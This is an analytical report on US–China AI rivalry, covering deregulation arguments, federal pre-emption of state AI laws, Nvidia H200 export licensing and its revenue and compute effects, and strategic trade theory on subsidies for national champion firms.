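A company's progress can lead a government to act, and that action can then change what companies earn, build or spend. Inferring these links is safer after checking whether the supposed cause came first, whether the decision-makers gave it as their reason, and what happened where the cause was absent. People often infer them from dates alone.

DeepSeek's R1 gave officials a new argument for a decision that President Trump had already made. Trump had promised before the election to repeal his predecessor's order on AI safety, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. A week later, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, his adviser David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right.

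### From a company's success to government support

South Korea offers a better example of a breakthrough prompting a government programme. On 15 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, completed a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. Two days later the government announced it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock". The order of events and her stated reason support a causal link. Still, officials can hardly have designed the whole programme in two days, so the match may have affected its timing more than its content. Canada had no comparable shock and announced a national AI strategy a year later, which suggests some governments would have acted anyway.

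A government may also come to treat a company as indispensable because so much private money depends on it. Nvidia's reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 may be an example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left over a scandal. On 17 November the board still said it did not intend to bring him back, but within a week it agreed to do so, after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors.

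The sequence suggests that the pressure worked, but not why Trump applied it. Huang had cultivated a close relationship with him, which could matter as much as Nvidia's size. In August 2025 Trump had demanded that the chief executive of Intel, a chipmaker with a much smaller market value, resign over his Chinese investments. The contrast fits the idea that Trump treated Nvidia differently because the AI boom had made it economically important, but comparing two companies isn't enough to separate the effect of that importance from the effect of Huang's friendship with Trump.

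### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that rivalry leads each state to remove safeguards. Companies and officials warn that rules will help the rival, so the government weakens or postpones them. The other government reasons in the same way, and both countries end up exposed to AI that nobody has checked properly. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

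1. A lead gained through deregulation lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
3. The security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of hasty deployment.

Leads in AI disappear quickly because computing gets cheaper, researchers change jobs and companies publish their models. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, but Chinese laboratories still closed much of the gap in performance. Rivals therefore obtain the same dangerous capabilities within months, while a country that dropped its rules to get ahead still has the risks.

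On the second assumption, Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries. For example, the median US review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision were 50% more likely to raise money, although the regulator may have picked stronger companies. He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that cost banks over $50 billion a year.

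Abiri's second point counts against the claim that deregulation speeds up the race. If good safety rules barely slow companies, removing them endangers the public without making the companies much faster. His argument therefore explains how rivalry weakens regulation better than it explains how weaker regulation accelerates AI.

The Chinese half of the argument has less support. China's final rules on generative AI, published in July 2023, dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the technology. But the rules kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial because its deliberations are secret. Beijing was also not copying American deregulation, since the Biden administration was still adding federal requirements that autumn.

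American attempts to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal policy, are a better test of his theory.

| Date | Federal move | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation | The Senate removes it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money | Colorado replaces its AI law in May 2026, during lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department |
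| February 2026 | The White House opposes a Utah bill on frontier AI | The bill dies in the state Senate |
| June 2026 | A House draft proposes a three-year freeze on state laws | 203 state lawmakers object |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas | Its Democratic co-author starts rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws |

Supporters of pre-emption explicitly gave the race as a reason for it. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order, begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". When the ten-year ban failed, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation told StateScoop that America could not win a global race while shackling its companies with conflicting state rules. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader,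 had earlier ruled out meaningful AI regulation in order to preserve American dominance, according to Responsible Statecraft.

But the argument failed in its clearest test, when the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the ban on state AI rules from Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and had the support of White House advisers. Some Republicans opposed it because they valued their own states' AI rules and feared losing internet grants, according to Axios (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had briefly agreed to a compromise, told the Senate that states had passed protections while Congress had not, IAPP reports. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the ban, listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", according to PBS.

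The White House had more success with individual states. Utah's AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Colorado's new law relies on notices to consumers and, according to the privacy group EPIC, drops important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Federal pressure probably contributed to both outcomes. It is much harder to show that fear of China drove that pressure, because companies have ordinary reasons to want fewer rules.

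Companies can make the same case without mentioning China. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), though the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December debate that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In California, lobbyists widely used such economic arguments against SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed.

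The FRONTIER Act also shows how much depends on domestic politics. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Rivalry with China had not eased in the meantime. Warnings about China have helped opponents of regulation, especially in the White House, but haven't been enough to get a pre-emption law through Congress.

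### From governments to companies

Government contracts can lower an industry's costs by paying for early production. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and the space programme. The military paid high prices while manufacturers learned to make the chips cheaply. The average price fell from about $50 that year to under $3 in 1968, by which time most chips went to other buyers. Technical progress would have reduced prices anyway, so measuring the contracts' effect would require a comparison with similar components that had no such customer.

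AI companies already have enormous private demand, so a government contract makes less difference to them. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, which brought in users but almost no money. Federal permits may matter more, and in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed them up for large data centres. To show that the order sped up construction, an analyst would have to compare build times for projects that need federal permits with those for similar projects that need only state and local approval.

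Export controls can push foreign companies to become more efficient. Nvidia designed the H800 chip for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024 and reserved part of each chip to manage communication with the others. Because this directly addresses the slower connections, the controls very probably influenced the design. DeepSeek's founder had said that year that his company's main problem was chip bans, not money.

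Export controls may not be the only reason for DeepSeek's efficiency. Abiri cites figures showing that the cost of running a model at the level of the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. The cheaper model came from Google, which faced no chip shortage from export controls. Competition for customers gives every company a reason to save compute. The controls give Chinese companies an additional reason and also encourage them to buy domestic chips.

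Official race language may attract investors too, although the evidence is weaker. On 20 July 2017, China published its plan to lead the world in AI. CB Insights, a research company, found that Chinese start-ups' share of worldwide AI start-up funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. But investment was already growing. SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, announced a $410 million funding round nine days before the plan appeared.

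Investors may also respond to public money rather than speeches. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja and colleagues found that private Chinese funds tend to follow government funds into companies. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher would need an announcement that surprised investors and came without subsidies or contracts. Few official AI plans meet both conditions.

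### What simulation games show

Since real cases are few and messy, researchers also study these interactions through role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen.

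Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 involved existing groups, including think tanks, university courses, students, AI companies and insurers, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Most players were in Europe or North America, so Westerners often played the Chinese side.

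| Type of race | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Between companies, without state backing | No overall frequency given; typical when states left companies alone |
| Between states through the companies they backed | Most games |
| Directly between states | A large minority of games, often after nationalisation |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several of the same channels as the real cases, though they give no exact counts for these categories. In the games, American companies often wanted favourable regulation in return for cooperating with their government, and in quite a few games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or policy favours. Governments mostly reacted to the companies' advances.

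The games can't show how often such races would happen in reality, or what would cause them. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments intervened early, so slow governments are partly a product of the rules. The teams came from only two countries, so it is unsurprising that players usually formed national blocs. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and wrote the paper. They had completed standard record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are more useful for finding plausible sequences of events, which researchers can look for in history.

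### What slows the races down

Even if companies and governments do provoke each other, the result need not be an endless spiral. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied war, modelled this problem for two rival states. His equations can be adapted to companies' effort, *x*, and governments' effort, *y*:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = mx − by + h

The terms on the left are the rates at which each side's effort grows. *k* and *m* measure how strongly each side responds to the other, *a* and *b* measure how strongly costs and restraint hold it back, and the constants *g* and *h* cover its other motives. Both efforts settle at a stable level if *ab* is greater than *km*, and keep growing if *km* is greater. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI, so feedback between the races isn't enough to show that they are out of control.

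Governments can strengthen the restraint by holding back their own companies. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators approved it. Several other Chinese companies opened their chatbots on the same day, which suggests that approval, rather than each company's technology, set the date. The process became easier with practice, and 346 services had registered by March 2025, according to Abiri.

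The companies' growth can provoke restraint. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The result doesn't show which policies those voters wanted, but many candidates had promised to address data centres and digital surveillance.

Restraint in one race can still speed up the other. A bill in Congress would permanently ban sales of the most advanced American chips to China. The ban would cost Nvidia revenue and might slow Chinese laboratories, but it would also give Beijing and its companies a stronger reason to invest in Huawei.

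## Judging chip sales to a rival state

When Nvidia sells AI chips to a Chinese company, the revenue appears in its accounts within months. Any harm to the United States is much harder to see, because it depends on what the buyer would have used instead. Nvidia's shareholders mostly need to know what the firm earns from the sale. A government also has to estimate how much the treasury receives, how much compute the buyer gains, how much of that compute the buyer could have got elsewhere, and how far the sale slows the buyer's own chip industry.

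### From a ban to a 25% charge

The American controls, which began in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had explained the aim shortly before. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

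Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits, such as the H800. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened those limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed an even slower chip, the H20. Depending on the number format, the older H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

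The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that in August Trump said Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China in exchange for licences. But in December Senator Mike Rounds, who had just met Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was not selling chips in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

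On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that was then one generation behind its best. This was close to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead that Sullivan had rejected. The details came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. It now reviews them case by case if they meet several conditions, including these:

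- The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Total shipments of the product to China are no more than half of those to customers in the United States.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment.
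- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and only just qualifies. The supply conditions mainly protect American companies that want to buy chips, and would help them even if the Chinese customer were harmless. By default, BIS still refuses sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

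The US government collects its 25% through a tariff on imports, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the importer pays the tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Trump set up the tariff by proclamation in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

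Beijing then held up the purchases. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that within days of Trump's announcement, Chinese regulators were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and considering whether to make them buy Chinese chips as well. By May 2026 about ten companies had American clearance, but none had received a chip, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. In August Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government was restricting some sales.

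### What Nvidia and the Treasury earned

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200 and H20, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts that at about 2.2% of the company's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's gross margin is usually around three-quarters, so if these sales were typical, they earned about $1.8 billion in gross profit before the government's charge.

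A 25% charge on $2.4 billion would yield $600 million, compared with $360 million under the earlier 15% share. Actual receipts may have been below $600 million, because a tariff applies to the declared import value, which can be lower than the final price. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $600 million would cover roughly 45 minutes of spending. Chinese customers may have paid part of the charge through higher prices. The charge does not reduce the security risk, because a chip can train the same model whether or not anyone has paid duty on it.

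Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later that week that older chips needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Nvidia was therefore giving up sales that the government still allowed. It may have decided that 2.2% of its data-centre revenue was not worth a fight with Congress, which was considering new restrictions.

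### How much compute China gained

The best public record of licences comes from documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, about 26% of the more than 3.4 million requested, Associated Press reports. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all the chips they had requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

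Critics were right that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to the Chinese military, as the list stood in November. But Business Today reports that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on it when officials approved their licences. Tencent was, and its 150,000 chips made up 17% of the total.

These are approvals, and most of the chips probably never reached China. Nvidia has not published the number it sold, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. The table assumes a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip and treats all of the quarter's sales as H200s. The committee's document did not give the mix of chips, so the ranges for approved and requested compute run from all H200s to all MI325Xs.

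| | Chips | Total TPP | Yield of a 25% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 60,000–96,000 (estimate) | 0.9–1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 14–18 billion | $5.5–8.8 billion |
| Requested | More than 3.4 million | 54–71 billion | $21–34 billion |

On these assumptions, the quarter's sales came to roughly a tenth of the approved chips. Sales in the previous quarter were smaller, at under 1% of data-centre revenue. If some of the chips were H20s, China gained less compute than the table suggests, because an H20 has about 15% of an H200's TPP.

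The transfer was still large by an AI lab's standards. If 80,000 H200s could work on one job at once, they would repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about a day and a half. In practice, several companies shared the chips and used many of them to serve customers.

The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have booked them as sold yet, or the number may be wrong. If the chips exist and Beijing lets them in, the amount of compute transferred will be several times higher.

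### What Chinese companies could get anyway

A chip sale adds less to China's capacity if the buyer would otherwise have smuggled or rented similar chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia chips into China, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that the diversion happened among its customers' customers.

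The best-known case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out the computing power of its Nvidia chips to customers including Chinese firms. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China, which the company denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. He also said that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and that Nvidia's top lawyer had put it on a no-sale list.

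According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, supporters of sales argue that smuggling shows controls leak and that stricter ones would leak too, while opponents reply that a lead is worth defending even with imperfect enforcement. How much legal sales add depends on how much smugglers already supply. They add little if smugglers meet most of Chinese laboratories' demand, but a lot if smugglers supply only a small amount at high prices. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* estimates that $10 billion in chips were diverted, which would be about four times the value of Nvidia's legal sales in the October quarter. There is also some technical evidence of diversion or foreign rental. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting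 they were trained on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

Renting was mostly legal until recently. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. On 16 November BIS restricted such rentals worldwide. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H200s, a little over a third of the 2,048 chips of similar speed that DeepSeek used to train V3.

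The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres that already provided this much access before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, can be exempt. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

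Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese companies relied heavily on rented chips. But the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because the agency thought it lacked the authority.

A government keeps more control when chips are rented to a rival than when they are sold, because it can order the data centre to cut off access. The United States has no practical way to recall an H200 once it is in Shenzhen. An analyst who thinks Chinese companies will get the compute either way might therefore prefer that they rent it.

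### Huang's case and Amodei's

Huang argues that banning sales gives Huawei a home market without American competition. Chinese chipmakers can then use the revenue to improve their products and sell them abroad. If Nvidia is allowed to compete, he argues, Chinese companies will keep depending on American technology, including CUDA, the software platform developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Huang told Congress in December that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*.

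A former congressman makes a similar argument from history in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the United States and its allies can restrict the equipment used in the advanced factories that Huawei needs to make its chips.

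Amodei thinks China will never develop the dependence on American chips that supporters of sales hope for. He wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He argued that this will take them many years and that American chips would give them a big boost in the meantime.

Much of their disagreement is about displacement. Suppose China imports *N* American chips, and each one reduces China's own production by the equivalent of *d* chips over the period that matters. China's net gain is then

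*N*(1 − *d*)

The effect of chip sales depends on *d*, the number of equivalent chips Huawei doesn't make because of each imported chip. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, *d* is close to zero at first, and 80,000 imported chips add about 80,000 to China's total. If *d* is 1, China gains no compute. China ends up with less compute only if *d* is above 1, which could happen if the lost revenue kept Huawei from expanding factories that would have produced chips for years.

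China can use imported chips as soon as it installs them, while any damage to Huawei's production comes later. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the competition will therefore worry more about the imports.

### What Chinese chip output shows

According to the Townhall column, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column opposes new controls and gives no source for these figures, so they are weak evidence. If they are right, Huawei's shipments grew by up to 90% while Nvidia was delivering very little to China legally. Huang would expect this growth, but so would Amodei, who thinks China will build up its industry whatever Washington does.

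The choice between them depends partly on whether Huawei was short of customers or short of chips. The evidence from 2025 mostly points to a shortage of chips. That July, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, cited an estimate that Huawei's main manufacturer would make only 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2025. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. In December he wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He expected its next chip, which would depend on Chinese factories, to be a step backwards. The 2026 shipments suggest that output did not collapse, but shipment numbers don't measure performance, so they can't settle whether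 he was right.

The size of the approved sales also counts against full displacement. By published specifications, Huawei's recent chips have between a third and four-fifths of an H200's TPP, so its 572,000 chips would equal about 190,000 to 460,000 H200s. If all 879,868 approved American chips had arrived in the same six months, China would have gained compute even if Huawei had lost every sale. Huang's argument would hold at that scale only if the imports caused Huawei much larger losses in later years.

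The best evidence for Huang's premise is that Beijing restricts imports of better chips, presumably because it thinks they would hurt China's own chipmakers. But these restrictions also weaken his conclusion, because they show that China can protect Huawei's market without an American ban. China can admit enough Nvidia chips to train its models and keep the rest of the market for Huawei, so the United States can't make it dependent on American chips just by offering to sell them.

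American policy also makes dependence on American chips unattractive to China. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, complained to the state-run Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. Chen Jing, another analyst the newspaper interviewed, estimated that China's existing H20s and H200s could sustain companies' current operations for 6 to 12 months. If so, Chinese companies would have time to find substitutes after a sudden American cut-off.

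Chen's account also suggests that the answer depends on what the chips are for. He says Chinese chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running a trained model, but that training a new one is harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. An American chip only slightly better than Huawei's, used mainly to run models, could take sales from Huawei while adding little that China lacks. An H200 is much more useful for training, so Amodei's objection to selling it is stronger. In 2025, Moolenaar proposed a rule along these lines that would let American companies sell chips slightly better than those China could make in volume, instead of setting the limit by how far the chips trail America's best.

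### What Congress may change

By early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three chip bills to its annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve their inclusion, did so on the day of Huang's Senate hearing. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for decades.

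| Bill | What it would do | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad | Nvidia's future sales, China's access to better chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips | Smuggling and diversion |
| Match Act | Extend restrictions on chipmaking equipment to allied suppliers, after a period of negotiation | China's own chip production |

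The AI Overwatch Act would also let Congress block chip licences, as The Business Times explains. Unless Congress voted to do so, the ban on Blackwell-class chips would leave the H200 under the January rule. The bill's remote-access provisions could give BIS firmer legal authority for its November rule.

The Match Act directly addresses Huang's worry about Huawei, because restricting equipment limits what Chinese factories can make whether or not China buys American chips. Its costs would fall on different companies, such as the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Lawmakers have softened a provision that would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, so that companies would instead need American permission.

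Nvidia has begun to accept controls that it used to resist. It belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its chip-tracking software. Huang also told senators that American companies should get the best chips first, though a year earlier Nvidia had lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

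## Judging subsidies for national champions

Export controls hold back a rival country's firms, while subsidies are meant to push a country's own firms ahead. Economists call a firm that its government favours in this way a national champion. Almost any subsidy helps the firm that receives it, but the country gains only if its residents get back more than its taxpayers paid.

James Brander and Barbara Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985) makes the best-known argument that subsidies for national champions can benefit the country paying them. In a market with many sellers, an export subsidy mostly benefits foreign buyers. But the paper shows that where a few firms earn high profits, a subsidy can move profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one, which is the core idea of strategic trade policy.

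### A worked example

Suppose one home firm and one foreign firm sell the same product in a third country. The price is 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as given, which economists call Cournot competition. If the foreign firm makes q₂ units, the home firm earns most by making

q₁ = (60 − q₂) / 2

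The same rule applies to the foreign firm, so each makes 20 units. The price is 60 and each firm earns 400.

The home firm would earn more if it could convince its rival that it was going to make 30 units, because the rival would then cut back to 15. The threat isn't believable, since a firm facing a rival that makes 20 units earns most by making 20 itself. A government subsidy of 15 a unit makes the threat believable by lowering the home firm's cost to 25 a unit. The home firm then makes 30 units, and the rival cuts back to 15.

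| | No subsidy | Home subsidy of 15 | Both subsidise at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home output | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Foreign output | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Price | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| Home firm's profit | 400 | 900 | 576 |
| Cost to home taxpayers | 0 | 450 | 288 |
| Home country's net income | 400 | 450 | 288 |
| Foreign country's net income | 400 | 225 | 288 |
| Third-country buyers' gain | 0 | 212.5 | 352 |

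The home country gains 50, the most any subsidy can achieve here. The firm gains 500, so its enthusiasm for the subsidy is a poor guide to the national interest.

The last column shows what happens if the foreign government retaliates. Each government's best reply to the other is then a subsidy of 12, and each country ends up with 288 instead of 400. Neither government wants to stop alone, because its country would then get only 256. The winners are the buyers in the third country, who get a cheaper product at the expense of taxpayers in the two subsidizing countries.

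### When foreigners own part of the champion

Brander and Spencer assumed that residents own the whole home firm. *Strategic Trade Policy with Internationally Owned Firms* (Welzel, 1994) dropped that assumption. Suppose residents own a share *e* of the home firm and nothing of its rival. The country keeps 900*e* − 450 with the subsidy of 15 and 400*e* without it. The subsidy therefore pays only if *e* is above 0.9, meaning that foreigners own less than 10% of the firm.

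A smaller subsidy can still benefit the country if foreigners own a small enough share of the firm. Starting from no subsidy, the first unit of subsidy costs taxpayers about 20 and raises the firm's profit by about 26.7, so residents must own at least three-quarters of the firm to get their 20 back. If foreigners own more than 25%, no subsidy benefits the country, and a small tax would be better. This threshold doesn't depend on the example's prices, but it does assume a straight demand line and equal costs.

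SoftBank's stake of about 13% would alone take OpenAI past the first threshold. In the model, a subsidy of 15 a unit would then lose 15 overall, and the best subsidy would be about 6 a unit. Corporate tax reduces the problem, because the treasury takes part of the profit before foreign shareholders receive theirs, but the effect is still large in real industries. Dick (1993) calculated in *Strategic Trade-Policy and Welfare* that existing American cross-ownership reduced the average best export subsidy by 47%, and in some industries cut it to less than a seventh of what it would otherwise have been.

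Cross-ownership can also discourage governments from subsidizing their champions against each other. Welzel found that if residents of each country own more than a sixth of the other country's firm, both governments do best by taxing their own champion, because hurting the rival firm would also hurt their own investors. But the firms then compete less, so buyers in the third country pay more.

### Why the subsidy may fail anyway

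In the model, a subsidy benefits the home country only if the foreign firm retreats. Eaton and Grossman showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) that whether it does depends on how firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities, a subsidy leads the home firm to charge less, and its rival cuts prices in response. The home firm still earns more once the subsidy is counted, but its gain is smaller than the cost to taxpayers, so the country loses. A tax generally works better because it leads the home firm to raise its price, the rival follows, and the home treasury keeps the tax.

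AI laboratories compete on both price and capacity. They publish prices and sometimes match each other's, but they also commit to compute years in advance, which limits how much they can sell and makes them more like the firms in the worked example. Bian, Head and Orr point out that industries are not labelled with the kind of competition that applies. Research is a further complication, because a laboratory that sees a subsidised rival catching up may spend more rather than retreat, as OpenAI's code reds suggest.

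The number of home firms matters as much as their behaviour. If the home country has two firms in the example and the foreign country still has one, the best subsidy is zero. With three home firms, the best policy is a tax, because a subsidy would mostly encourage them to take sales from one another. The United States has five large laboratories, so Brander and Spencer's argument is weaker for an American subsidy open to all of them than for a European subsidy for a single company.

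Even a government with the right model needs quite accurate estimates of costs and demand, and the officials setting the rate would depend on figures from the firm that wants the money. In the example, a subsidy of 30 a unit, twice the best level, eliminates the whole gain, and a larger one leaves the country worse off. The taxes that pay for the subsidy also discourage some work and investment. The example's gain of 50 on spending of 450 disappears if raising each dollar costs the economy more than 11 cents, and American budget guidance from 1992 assumed a cost of 25 cents.

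Lobbying biases these errors in one direction. In *AI and International Trade*, Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) warned that strategic subsidies encourage firms to capture the process that decides who gets them. They also thought AI met all the conditions one scholar had identified as likely to start a trade war.

### Learning and spillovers

Another argument for subsidies is that firms do too little research from the country's point of view, and this argument holds even if subsidies take no profit from foreigners. A firm's research trains people and produces ideas that other companies use without paying, but the firm ignores those benefits when it decides how much to spend. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik review this argument and the evidence for it. They find that newer studies, which compare supported industries more carefully with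 others, report more favourable results for industrial policy than older studies did. For example, Lane's work on South Korea found that the heavy industries the government promoted in the 1970s kept growing faster than other industries after the support ended.

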